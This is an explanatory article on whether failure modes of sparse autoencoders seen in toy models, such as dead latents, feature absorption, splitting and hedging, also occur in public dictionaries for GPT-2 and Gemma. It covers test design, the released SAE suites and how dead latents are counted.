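# Do the failures of sparse autoencoders in toy models also occur in GPT-2 and Gemma?

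## What a sparse autoencoder does, and how a toy model exposes its failures

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that a person can interpret one at a time. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network arrives at its outputs. Researchers have published SAEs for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, for Gemma, a family of open models from Google, and for several other models.

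An SAE can misdescribe the activity it breaks up. These errors are easiest to see in toy models, which are small artificial set-ups. The experimenter chooses a toy model's true components in advance and can compare them with what the SAE finds. Nobody knows the true components of GPT-2 or Gemma, so researchers have to test for each error there indirectly.

### Activations, features and superposition

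A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called the activation vector, which later layers use in their computations. The individual entries of this vector, called neurons, often make poor units for explaining what the model does. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

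Many researchers therefore look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the entries of the vector, and it may run along one neuron or cut across many. A feature, in the sense used here, is a property that the model itself represents, such as "this text is in French", and the working assumption is that each feature has a direction of its own. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions d, each multiplied by the strength x of its feature:

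a = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + xₙdₙ

This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The survey cites support for a weak form, in which some concepts have directions, and many counterexamples to the claim that all concepts do.

A 50-dimensional space can hold only 50 directions at right angles to one another. If a model represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, and measuring one feature also picks up a little of the others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call this superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). It helps the model when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time.

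*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. The first feature adds 1 and the second subtracts 1. If we read a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second, we make a mistake only when both fire, because they cancel to zero and we detect neither. If each feature fires independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², or once in 400 samples at p = 0.05. This method recovers a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 95% at p = 0.05 and zero at p = 0.5. A purely linear method recovers at most half, however rare the features are.

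The idea that large language models store their features in superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that neurons can have several meanings without superposition, and that methods like SAEs can return readable units even from a network without superposition.

### The two maps of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE passes an activation a through two maps:

z = σ(Ea + b)

â = Dz + c

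The first map, the encoder, turns the activation into a longer list z. Each entry of z is one latent, and the function σ determines whether it fires. σ is usually a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The second map, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the latents that fired. Each latent has a decoder direction, one column of the matrix D, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its strength. Together, the decoder directions form the dictionary. The terms b and c are constant offsets. Much of the literature also calls a latent a "feature", but it is useful to keep the two words separate because a latent may not coincide with a feature of the model.

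In the original design, training adjusts both maps to minimise

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of the latents' activation strengths. Designers usually fix the columns of D, the decoder directions, at length one. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without making z any sparser, by shrinking z and lengthening the columns of D to compensate.

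Training rewards an accurate reconstruction from few or weakly active latents, but neither term in the loss measures whether those latents match the model's true features. Researchers hope that the true features give the lowest loss. Several of the failures described below occur because a different set of latents gives a lower one.

The main designs differ mostly in how they keep the number of active latents low:

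- The L1 SAE uses the penalty above, which has the side effect of pulling every latent's strength below its proper value.
- The TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest latents on each token.
- The BatchTopK SAE keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of tokens, so that k is an average and single tokens can use more or fewer.
- The JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and penalises the number of active latents rather than their strength.
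- The Matryoshka SAE trains nested portions of the dictionary, each of which has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it.

### Planting features and looking for them

To test this hope, an experimenter builds activations from features they choose. They pick a direction for each feature and give it a probability of firing. For each sample, they randomly choose which features fire according to these probabilities and add up the directions of those that do. They then train an SAE on these sums as they would on a language model's activations. Finally, they compare the SAE's decoder directions with the ones they chose, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions.

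Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give an example small enough to follow by hand. It has four features in a 50-dimensional space, whose directions are random unit vectors at right angles to one another. Feature 0 fires on 25% of samples and features 1, 2 and 3 on 5% each, independently and always with strength 1. About 64% of samples therefore contain no feature, 21% contain feature 0 alone, 10% contain one of the rarer features alone, and 4% contain two or more. A sample with features 0 and 2 is the sum of their directions, d₀ + d₂, which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each direction.

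The SAE has four latents and an L1 penalty with λ = 0.00003, and it trains on 100 million samples. It recovers everything. Each latent takes one feature, its decoder direction matches the planted direction, and its encoder fires for that feature and no other. A table of cosines between latents and features would hold a single 1 in every row and zeros elsewhere. Had one latent learned the sum of features 0 and 1 instead, its row would show 0.71 twice, and the error would be plain to see. (Recovery does break down in the same set-up once feature 1 fires only in the company of feature 0, which is the starting point for the study of absorption.)

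This is close to the easiest case, because four directions fit into 50 dimensions without overlap, leaving no superposition to undo, and the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. With thousands of features, the experimenter also needs a scoring rule. In their interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, took each planted feature's highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction and averaged these values. A common alternative, which *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes as the conventional one, counts a feature as recovered if its best match passes a fixed threshold. Other studies pair latents and features one to one. A rule based only on best matches doesn't account for duplicate or dead latents, and a percentage under one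 rule can't be converted into a percentage under another.

A latent's decoder direction can closely match a feature even if the latent doesn't fire when that feature is present. Shi and colleagues summarise a toy experiment with 22 planted features, each matched by a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. In a well-trained dictionary, 2 of the 22 matching latents never fired when their features were present. In a degraded dictionary, as many as 17 never did. A full comparison therefore has to cover the encoder as well as the decoder.

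Low reconstruction error does not show that an SAE has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs on 3,200 features planted in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gives each SAE the right width and sparsity. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed roughly 70% of the variance but found almost none of the features. Their reconstruction scores would not have revealed this failure without the planted directions to compare against. Shi and colleagues report that when all features fired equally often, BatchTopK and JumpReLU reached a cosine similarity of 0.8 with only 3 planted directions, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them.

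### Origins, 2022 and 2023

Barez and colleagues trace the mathematics behind sparse autoencoders to work in the 1990s that decomposed natural images into sparse components and compared these with the responses of cells in the visual cortex. The 2022 toy model of Elhage and colleagues led to its use on today's networks. They trained a small network to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions, such as 20 features into 5, and then reconstruct the list. When the features were dense, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues say they used synthetic features because they had no ground truth for real ones.

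Their experiment showed how a network can put features into superposition. Later the same year, the Conjecture report examined how to extract them. Its toy data had 512 features in 256 dimensions, some more frequent than others and some correlated. A plain L1 autoencoder recovered the features when λ was within about a tenfold range, even with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. When λ was too low, the autoencoder could reconstruct the data well but miss the features.

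Sharkey, Braun and Millidge then trained SAEs on a six-layer language model of their own. They had no known features to compare the decoder with, so they relied on three signs that had accompanied good recovery in the toy data. Dead latents should appear once the dictionary is too large, the loss should level off around the right penalty, and dictionaries of different sizes should agree on their directions. In the layer they took as representative, no dead latents appeared even in the largest dictionaries, the loss had no clear peak, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different directions. They list possible reasons, including dictionaries that were still too small, incomplete training, noise in the activations, and features that are not single directions.

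A co-author of the report later wrote that the language-model SAEs were probably undertrained. A follow-up on a far smaller language model produced plots much closer to the toy ones. The original mismatch could have come from at least three sources (the language model, the toy data or the SAE's training), and the plots alone were not enough to tell which.

Two groups applied the method to language models in 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used existing models. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, used a model with a single layer of 512 neurons, and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations. They noticed that latents came in families that grew with the dictionary. With 512 latents, one responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With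 4,096, three did: one preferred letters, one preferred digits, and one fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384, there were many more. Bricken and colleagues named this feature splitting and considered it benign, conjecturing that a small dictionary coarsely summarizes a finer set of true features. They also wrote that toy models with known ground truth had been crucial to their early progress, and that they had searched for a long time for an equally clear measure on a real model without finding a satisfactory one.

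### The failures, and the missing ground truth

The table defines the failures that later work has described and lists how each would show up in a comparison with planted features. Dense latents may not be a failure, since a model may well have properties present on most tokens.

| Failure | What happens | Trace beside planted features |
|---|---|---|
| Dead latent | A latent never fires over a stated number of tokens. | Its firing count is zero, whatever its direction. |
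| Dense latent | A latent fires on a large share of tokens. | It fires far more often than any planted feature. |
| Feature splitting | One feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower latents in a larger or sparser one. | Several latents divide the occurrences of one planted feature among them. |
| Feature absorption | A general latent stays silent on some of its cases because a more specific latent carries its direction there. | The specific latent points partly along the general feature, and the general latent misses samples. |
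| Composed latent | A latent stands for a combination of independent features, such as "blue square", in place of its parts. | Its direction lies between two planted directions that have no tendency to fire together. |
| Feature hedging | An SAE with too few latents, or too few active ones, mixes correlated features into one latent. | Its direction leans towards planted features that tend to fire with its own. |

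Nobody can fill in the right-hand column for GPT-2 or Gemma. Their developers chose the architecture and the training text but didn't specify the features, so the number of features, their directions and how often they fire are all unknown. The width of a dictionary doesn't reveal the number of features, because the researcher chooses it. The nearest substitute for a planted direction is a probe, a linear classifier trained to detect a labelled property from the activations. A probe supplies a direction to compare with, but only for properties that somebody has labelled, and the model may not use the property as a single feature.

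Shi and colleagues point out that calling a merged latent an error requires saying what it should have recovered. Networks sometimes merge correlated features themselves, and if an SAE reproduces that merger, it describes the network correctly. The experimenter knows which case applies in a toy data set, but in Gemma the same latent could come from a faulty SAE on a model that keeps two properties apart or a faithful SAE on a model that merges them.

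More than one dictionary may also fit the activations. Barez and colleagues explain that the classical recovery guarantees require nearly perpendicular directions. When directions overlap strongly, different sparse combinations can add up to the same activation, and the researchers think strong overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models.

Experiments with planted features show only how an SAE handles data the experimenter chose to generate. Later benchmarks plant up to 16,384 features, with hierarchies and correlations meant to resemble language. But Shi and colleagues stress that applying a result to a trained network requires checking how that network's features fire and how it represents them, and both are unknown.

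## Deciding what would count as a confirmation, and in which dictionaries

A researcher checking GPT-2 or Gemma for a failure seen in toy models has to choose a sign of the failure that can be detected without knowing the model's true features, and a set of dictionaries to examine. Both choices limit what a result can establish.

### From a toy result to a test

The absorption study by Chanin and colleagues shows how to build such a test. They started with a toy model whose four features an SAE had recovered perfectly, then changed only when feature 1 fired. It still fired on 5% of samples, but now only when feature 0 did. The SAE still recovered features 2 and 3, but it no longer separated features 0 and 1. Turning this result into a test on Gemma takes five steps.

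1. State the mechanism. When features 0 and 1 occur together, an SAE with one latent for each has to fire both, at a cost of 2λ under the L1 penalty. If latent 1 learns the sum of the two directions instead, it can rebuild the activation alone with a strength of √2, which costs about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is just as good, so training favours the merged latent.
2. Derive a signature that is visible without the planted features. The general latent goes silent on some tokens that have its property. On those tokens a more specific latent fires, and its decoder direction points partly along the general one.
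3. Choose a substitute for ground truth. Chanin and colleagues chose spelling, because nobody disputes which words start with S. They trained a probe for each letter on activations from Gemma 2 2B, using 80% of the words and keeping 20% for testing. The probe's direction stands in for the general feature, and its correct detections mark where the general latent should have fired.
4. Predict how the signature moves with width and L0. A wider dictionary has more room for latents that respond to single words, and a tighter limit on active latents makes each saved firing more valuable. Absorption should therefore rise with width and fall as L0 rises.
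5. Add a control that should show nothing. In one Gemma dictionary, the latent for "starts with S" was silent on the word "short", and ablation showed that a latent for that word carried the letter information instead. If the information lies in the part of this latent that points along the probe, removing that part should leave ablation with nothing to reveal. Chanin and colleagues removed it, and the effect disappeared.

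Other controls test whether a measure responds to almost anything. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checks general quality scores on 16,384 planted features. The checks include features too rare for the SAE to have learned, SAEs with random weights, and an SAE with shuffled decoder directions. An artificial SAE built from the planted directions provides the opposite control, because a measure of failure should be zero on it. The audit leaves out the absorption score because it measures one failure rather than overall quality.

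The table applies the same reasoning to each failure.

| Failure | Cause in toy models | Expected signature in a real dictionary | Change with width and L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead latent | The SAE has more latents than it can use, and a latent that stops firing no longer learns. | It fires on none of a stated number of tokens, often 10 million. | Rises with width; falls as L0 rises. |
| Dense latent | Weak sparsity pressure lets one latent help to rebuild many unrelated tokens, or the feature itself is common. | It fires on more than 10% of tokens. | Rises with L0; no clear prediction for width. |
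| Feature splitting | With latents to spare, the SAE gives parts of a feature their own latents. | A probe allowed two latents clearly beats a probe allowed one. | Rises with width; falls as L0 rises. |
| Feature absorption | A specific feature always comes with a general one, and merging them saves a firing. | The general latent is silent where a probe detects its property, and a specific latent supplies the direction. | Rises with width; falls as L0 rises. |
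| Composed latent | One latent for a frequent pair of independent features saves a firing. | It fires only when both parts are present, and its direction breaks up into theirs. | Rises with width; falls as L0 rises. |
| Feature hedging | The SAE has too few latents for correlated features, and mixing them lowers the reconstruction error. | When the SAE gains latents, its old decoder directions shift along the new ones. | Falls with width; worst at very low L0. |

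Width helps to distinguish absorption from hedging, because absorption should become more common as the dictionary grows and hedging less common. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traces this difference to the loss, in which the sparsity penalty causes absorption and the reconstruction error causes hedging. Splitting, absorption and composed latents should all become more common in wide, sparse dictionaries, so neither width nor L0 can separate them, and the test has to rely on the signature of each.

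Some of the predictions also have better support than others. Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, reports from experience that a weaker sparsity penalty leaves fewer latents dead but encourages dense ones. The prediction for composed latents is closer to a conjecture. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, find it plausible that the sparsity penalty makes wide SAEs use latents for frequent combinations of features. They list the question as an open problem, as do McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) in *Gemma Scope 2*.

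### What can stand in for the true features

The most direct substitute is a probe, which classifies every token and provides a direction to compare with the decoder. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) collected 61 labelled yes-or-no data sets and looked for the single latent that best predicted each label. They warn that this "leans on strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural". A probe may also detect information that the model holds but never uses.

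The label may also group inputs differently from the model. Chanin gives the example of the letter L, which a model might store as two features, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter. In a Gemma dictionary for layer 0, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words with a capital L and another for words with a lowercase one. Each latent misses many cases when measured against a probe for "starts with L", yet both may be correct.

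Ablation tests whether the model relies on the information in a latent. In the spelling experiments, the prompt gives a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter the model must supply. The researchers set one latent to zero at the new word and measure the change in the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. They add back the SAE's reconstruction error, so any change comes from the removed latent.

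The ablation test works only while the first-letter information is still at the word. Past layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, the model has already copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, so ablation at the word has little effect, and a null result there doesn't rule out absorption. The test also requires one latent to have a much larger effect than the rest, so it misses absorption shared among several latents. It counts a case only when the general latent doesn't fire at all, which excludes cases where that latent fires weakly. Chanin and colleagues think their count is probably an underestimate.

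*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, replaces ablation with a geometric criterion, which requires the specific latent to supply at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe. This criterion works at every layer but, unlike ablation, provides no evidence that the model uses the latent.

Testing an SAE by retraining it with one change requires no labels. In the hedging study, Chanin and colleagues add 64 latents to a trained SAE, continue training both it and an unchanged copy on the same text, and compare the latents the two share. If an old latent had mixed in a feature that a new latent now covers, the old latent's decoder direction should shift along the new latent's direction. The control is the shift along random directions, which reflects chance alone.

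The method misses a mixture if none of the new latents picks up the feature involved. It also compares two SAEs with each other, not with the model, so a shift doesn't prove that the wider SAE is right. The researchers attribute the shift to hedging because, in toy models, absorption changes the general latent's encoder but not its decoder. If absorption also changes decoder directions in a language model, the measure would count some absorption as hedging.

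The last substitute is a Meta-SAE, a second SAE trained on the decoder directions of the first. According to Chanin and colleagues, it broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "Physicist" and "starts with E". The method could expose composed latents without labels, but the breakdown shows only that one direction is close to a sum of others. The first SAE may have composed the latent from separate features, or the model may have a real Einstein feature whose direction is close to those of related features. The second SAE can also absorb, split or compose features, so its parts are no more certain to be true features than the latents it breaks down.

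Researchers can combine substitutes that have different weaknesses. The absorption test uses a probe to find the missed cases and ablation to show that the model depends on the specific latent in those cases. Even so, one failure can hide another. In an early version of their benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues found little absorption in SAEs with a plain ReLU. After they improved the training, ReLU SAEs showed more absorption than any other design. They think absorption was low at first because a large share of the latents were dead.

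### Four grades of evidence

The evidence that a toy failure also occurs in a language model falls into four grades:

- Confirmed in a released suite. The signature appears in dictionaries published for general use, it moves with width or L0 as the mechanism predicts, and the control shows nothing.
- Confirmed only in SAEs trained for the study. The evidence is just as specific, but the researchers trained the dictionaries themselves.
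- Symptom seen but cause not isolated. Something like the signature appears, but at least one other explanation would produce it too.
- Untested. Nobody has run a test on GPT-2 or Gemma that could detect the failure, whether for lack of effort or for lack of a substitute.

The first two grades differ because researchers rarely have the resources to train at the scale of a published suite. The hedging experiments, for instance, use Gemma 2 2B SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, while Google trained its SAEs on 4 to 16 billion. A failure found only in the smaller runs might disappear with more training.

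Dense latents are an example of how the third grade arises. Lieberum and colleagues plotted how often latents fire in Gemma Scope and found a cluster that fire extremely often. The plot alone isn't enough to tell whether these latents are errors or correspond to properties that Gemma represents on most tokens.

A grade applies to one failure in one group of dictionaries, and it doesn't measure how much harm the failure does. A negative result is evidence that a failure is absent only if the same measure detects that failure where an experimenter has deliberately introduced it.

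### The public dictionaries for GPT-2 and Gemma

Most of the suites below include SAEs for the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Some also include separate SAEs for a layer's attention, which moves information between tokens, and its MLP, which processes each token on its own.

| Suite | Architecture | Where | Widths | L0 | Training tokens | Repeat seeds or checkpoints |
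|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom, for GPT-2 small | L1 | Residual stream, all 12 layers | About 25,000 | 12 to 71, one value per layer | 300 million | None listed |
| OpenAI, for GPT-2 small | TopK | Five sites in a layer | 32,768 and 131,072 | Fixed by k | Not given in the README | None listed |
| Gemma Scope, for Gemma 2 | JumpReLU | Three sites in every layer of the 2B and 9B models; residual stream at three layers of the 27B | About 16,000 to 1 million | Several values per site | 4, 8 or 16 billion, depending on width | None listed |
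| Gemma Scope 2, for Gemma 3 | JumpReLU with a Matryoshka loss | Three sites in every layer, five model sizes | About 16,000 to 1 million | Targets from 10 to 150 | Not given in the technical paper | Extra seeds for one setting at four depths; no checkpoints listed |

Bloom trained one SAE per layer of GPT-2 small, all with the same width and the same λ of 0.00008. Researchers can use this suite to look for a failure at every depth, but not to test a prediction about width. L0 varies, but it varies along with depth. Georg Lang pointed out to Bloom that this happens because activations grow in later layers, and the squared reconstruction error grows faster with their size than the L1 penalty does. The same λ therefore encourages sparsity less strongly in later layers. Someone else pointed out a mistake in the code for reviving dead latents, and Bloom confirmed that the code hadn't worked as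 intended. The number of dead latents in these dictionaries partly reflects that mistake.

Other community releases cover some of what is missing. The *GPT2-Small* page on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAEs, lists a second set by Bloom, from July 2024, meant for studying feature splitting. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* offers SAEs for attention outputs, and *gpt2 small sparse autoencoders* offers SAEs for the residual stream and the MLP outputs, each trained on 1 billion tokens.

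OpenAI's repository *Sparse autoencoders* (2024) contains TopK SAEs for the residual stream before and after the MLP, the outputs of attention and the MLP, and the MLP's neurons. The narrower dictionaries have 32,768 latents and the wider ones 131,072, according to Neuronpedia's *2-MLP_32K-OAI* and *0-RES_POST_128K-OAI*. Comparing the two widths is a basic test of the effect of width, but a difference between them could also come from unequal training. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens a GPT-2 SAE needs to converge grows roughly as its width to the power 0.6, so a dictionary four times as wide needs about 2.3 times as many.

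OpenAI trained these SAEs on passages of only 64 tokens, which makes results on longer texts harder to interpret. The training code is public, so researchers can repeat a run with a new seed and see whether a failure recurs. The results would be evidence of the second grade, because they would come from SAEs the researchers trained themselves.

Gemma Scope is much better suited to testing the predictions. It contains over 2,000 SAEs, with several levels of sparsity for each combination of model, site, layer and width. Every layer of Gemma 2 2B has residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and every layer of the 9B model has them with about 16,000 and 131,000. At layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at six widths, each double the last, from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents. They did this to study feature splitting, but the same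 SAEs can be used to test for absorption, which should rise with each doubling.

The SAEs in the ladder differ in more than width. They share the same values of λ, but their L0 can differ, so a researcher has to check that the dictionaries being compared are about equally sparse. The narrowest SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens and the other five widths on 8 billion. If the GPT-2 rule for convergence also holds for Gemma, the widest of those five would need about five times as many tokens as the narrowest of the five, but both got the same number. The SAEs with 1 million latents were trained on 16 billion tokens with a different range of λ, and they don't belong to the ladder.

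Gemma Scope also lacks repeat seeds and intermediate checkpoints, the copies saved during training that would show whether a failure fades as training continues. The SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B for their benchmark partly fill this gap. They cover seven designs at layer 12, with checkpoints for two of those designs.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 in December. It covers Gemma 3 in sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. Every layer has SAEs with about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, at L0 targets of 10 and 100. At four depths, McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs in more combinations, with up to four widths and L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150. Their penalty steers each SAE towards a chosen L0, which lets a researcher vary width while keeping sparsity roughly fixed. The original Gemma Scope SAEs allow this less precisely.

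The names of the SAEs indicate only a range for L0, and two sources give different figures for the top range. It is 90 to 150 in Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* and 60 to 150 in Google's model card, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*. The card refers users to a configuration file for the exact value.

One combination of width and L0 also has dictionaries trained with extra random seeds at the same four depths. A researcher can use them to check whether a failure recurs when only the seed changes, but not whether it recurs equally often at other widths.

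Gemma Scope 2 is less suitable for testing whether ordinary SAEs fail, because its developers trained it to avoid two of the failures. A frequency penalty targets dense latents, and McDougall and colleagues report that an aggressive version eliminates every latent that fires on more than 10% of tokens. The absence of such latents therefore can't show whether Gemma 3 has features that common. The Matryoshka loss is supposed to reduce absorption. The hedging study by Chanin and colleagues suggests that it does, but that it also increases hedging, because the inner portions of the dictionary behave like very narrow SAEs.

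The release lists no matching SAEs without these two additions, so it cannot show the effect of either addition. Comparing it with the original Gemma Scope doesn't settle this either, because the language model and the sparsity penalty also changed.

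## Counting dead latents

Dead latents are the easiest failure to look for in a public dictionary, because counting them takes only some text and a record of which latents fire, with no probe or planted features. Dead latents also affect the other tests, because they make a dictionary effectively narrower than its stated width. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) gives the example of an SAE with 32,000 latents, 70% of them dead, which can represent at most 9,600 concepts. A 16,000-latent SAE with no dead latents could represent more.

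### Why latents die

Training adjusts each weight according to how much a small change to it would change the loss. If a latent's raw value (the encoder's result before σ) is well below zero, a small change in its encoder weights leaves it silent, so the loss stays the same and the weights get no adjustment. The decoder direction gets none either, because the SAE multiplies it by zero. A latent that is silent on every token therefore gets no adjustments to its own weights that could make it active again. In a TopK SAE, the same happens to a latent whose raw value is positive but never among the k largest.

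Many latents can be dead before training begins. Simon and colleagues trace this to activation outliers, which are entries of the activation vector that are large and nearly constant across tokens. Suppose one entry is about 1,000 on every token, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a starting weight of +0.01 on the large entry gets a constant +10 from it, which outweighs the contributions of the other entries, so the latent fires on every token. With a weight of −0.01, the latent gets −10 and never fires.

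The general case works the same way. If μ is the mean activation and w is a latent's encoder weights, its raw value at the start of training is

w·a = w·μ + w·(a − μ)

The first term is the same for every token, and only the second depends on the text. Simon and colleagues measure the balance between them with γ = ‖μ‖/‖s‖, where s lists the standard deviation of each entry. With random starting weights, both terms are approximately normally distributed, with spreads in the ratio γ to 1. A latent is dead from the start if its constant term is so negative that even the largest upward swing in the second term can't bring it above zero. In a sample of 100,000 activations, the largest swing is about 4.26 standard deviations, so the expected share of such latents is

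Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is about 1 in 100,000 at γ = 1, 20% at γ = 5 and 39% at γ = 15, and it can't exceed 50%. The TopK rule silences many more. With 8,192 latents and k = 64, the corresponding formula gives about 98% at γ = 15. That agrees with the roughly 98% that Simon and colleagues observed at the start of training on AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure with a γ of about 15. GPT-2's γ is below 1, so almost none of its latents should start out dead.

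They checked the formulas on synthetic activations, where they could set γ directly, and on 454 combinations of model and layer. Across the real layers, the rank correlation between γ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for latents whose values are always negative and 0.89 for latents that are never in the top k.

Latents can also die during training. When Simon and colleagues trained an L1 SAE on an image model, no latents were dead at the start, but about 80% were dead by the end under the strongest penalty they tried. Too high a learning rate also kills latents. A third cause is the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, which usually keeps a running average of past adjustments. When a latent fires after a long inactive period, an outdated average can produce an update large enough to make it inactive again.

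### Reviving them

Remedies for dead latents either restart them, give them an artificial training signal, or prevent them from starting out dead. Resampling restarts dead latents at intervals during training by giving them new weights that point towards activations the SAE reconstructs badly.

Auxiliary losses supply a signal. The best known is AuxK, from Gao and colleagues. It takes the current reconstruction error e = a − â and has the strongest of the dead latents, typically 512 of them, produce their own reconstruction ê of that error. Training then minimises

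L + α‖e − ê‖²

with α usually 1/32. Dead latents now affect the loss, so they receive adjustments, at a cost of about 10% more computation. Gao and colleagues also start each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction, so that it initially reads the same direction it writes.

In tests on GPT-2 small with a dictionary of about 2 million latents and k = 32, up to 90% of latents died without these remedies. AuxK and the parallel start accounted for most of the improvement. The number of dead latents usually spiked early in training and then fell. With both remedies, only 7% of latents were dead in a 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4.

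AuxK is less effective against outliers. Its loss passes the dead latents through a ReLU, so a latent whose raw value is negative on every input still gets no gradient. Such a latent can revive only if the SAE's bias, which the encoder subtracts from each activation, gradually learns the mean. In synthetic data with γ = 20, Simon and colleagues found that latents excluded only by the top-k rule revived within about 200,000 steps, but some with negative values were still dead after 2 million. AuxK helped mainly by keeping other latents from falling below zero while the SAE adjusted, and it didn't make the bias learn the mean any faster.

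A simpler remedy is to set the bias to the mean activation, or a similar central point, before training. On ESM3, another protein model, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training and 25% with AuxK, but almost none with a centred start. Centring failed on one model in the study, Evo1, which is trained on genomes. In Evo1, 4 of 4,096 directions carry 99% of the variance, so only latents aligned with those directions ever reach the top k. Rescaling the activations to equal variance in every direction removed the remaining dead latents.

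### How long a silence counts as death

A count of dead latents depends on choices that are easy to overlook:

1. Choose the text. It should resemble the SAE's training data, because a latent for Korean will look dead on an English sample. Leave out special tokens, such as those that mark the start of a document.
2. Fix the number of tokens.
3. Define firing. The usual rule is any value above zero after σ, including the top-k selection if there is one.
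4. Separate the training window from the final count. During training, the code labels a latent dead if it has been silent for a set number of recent tokens. The final count uses the finished SAE on a fresh sample.

Sample sizes differ by up to a thousandfold between studies. Simon and colleagues call a latent dead if it never fires on 100,000 held-out examples. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark with thousands of planted features, uses 1 million samples. Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) measures how often latents fire over 100 million tokens, which come from a different collection of web text than the SAEs were trained on.

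If a latent fires on average once in 10 million tokens and its firings are independent, the chance that it stays silent for n tokens is (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−n/10,000,000). In a sample of 1 million tokens, that chance is about 90%. When a latent with an unknown firing rate p stays silent for n tokens, setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound on p of about 3/n. The sample therefore can't establish that the latent never fires.

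| Sample size | Chance that a once-in-10-million latent looks dead | Highest firing rate consistent with silence (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 99% | Once in 33,000 |
| 1 million | 90% | Once in 330,000 |
| 10 million | 37% | Once in 3.3 million |
| 100 million | Below 0.01% | Once in 33 million |

These figures are optimistic for real text because tokens from the same document are related. A latent for chess notation, for example, may fire fifty times in one article and then not again for millions of tokens. A sample drawn from many documents is therefore more informative than an equally large one from a few.

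Counting dead latents on a fixed sample can make the death rate appear to rise with width even if no latent has died, because the average firing rate across a dictionary is L0 divided by the width. In an SAE with 8,192 latents and an L0 of 64, the average latent fires once in 128 tokens, so a sample of 100,000 tokens is plenty. With 2 million latents and an L0 of 32, the average latent fires about once in 65,000 tokens. Even if every latent fired at exactly that rate, the same sample would miss about a fifth of them. Lieberum and colleagues found that most latents in Gemma Scope fire less often as the dictionary gets wider.

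Rarity can't explain why Gao and colleagues found 90% of latents dead without remedies, because a latent in that dictionary firing at the average rate would fire about 150 times in their 10-million-token window. Repeating the count on a larger sample can reveal smaller effects of rarity. If the number of dead latents falls, some of them were only rare. Simon and colleagues did this for their narrower SAEs and found that the count levelled off at around 100,000 examples.

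### A case where the rare features are known

An experimenter who plants the features knows how rarely a useful latent could fire. The rarest feature in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark fires about 5 times in 10,000 samples, or roughly 500 times in the million samples used to count dead latents. A latent that fires only a few times in those million samples, or never, isn't reliably detecting any planted feature.

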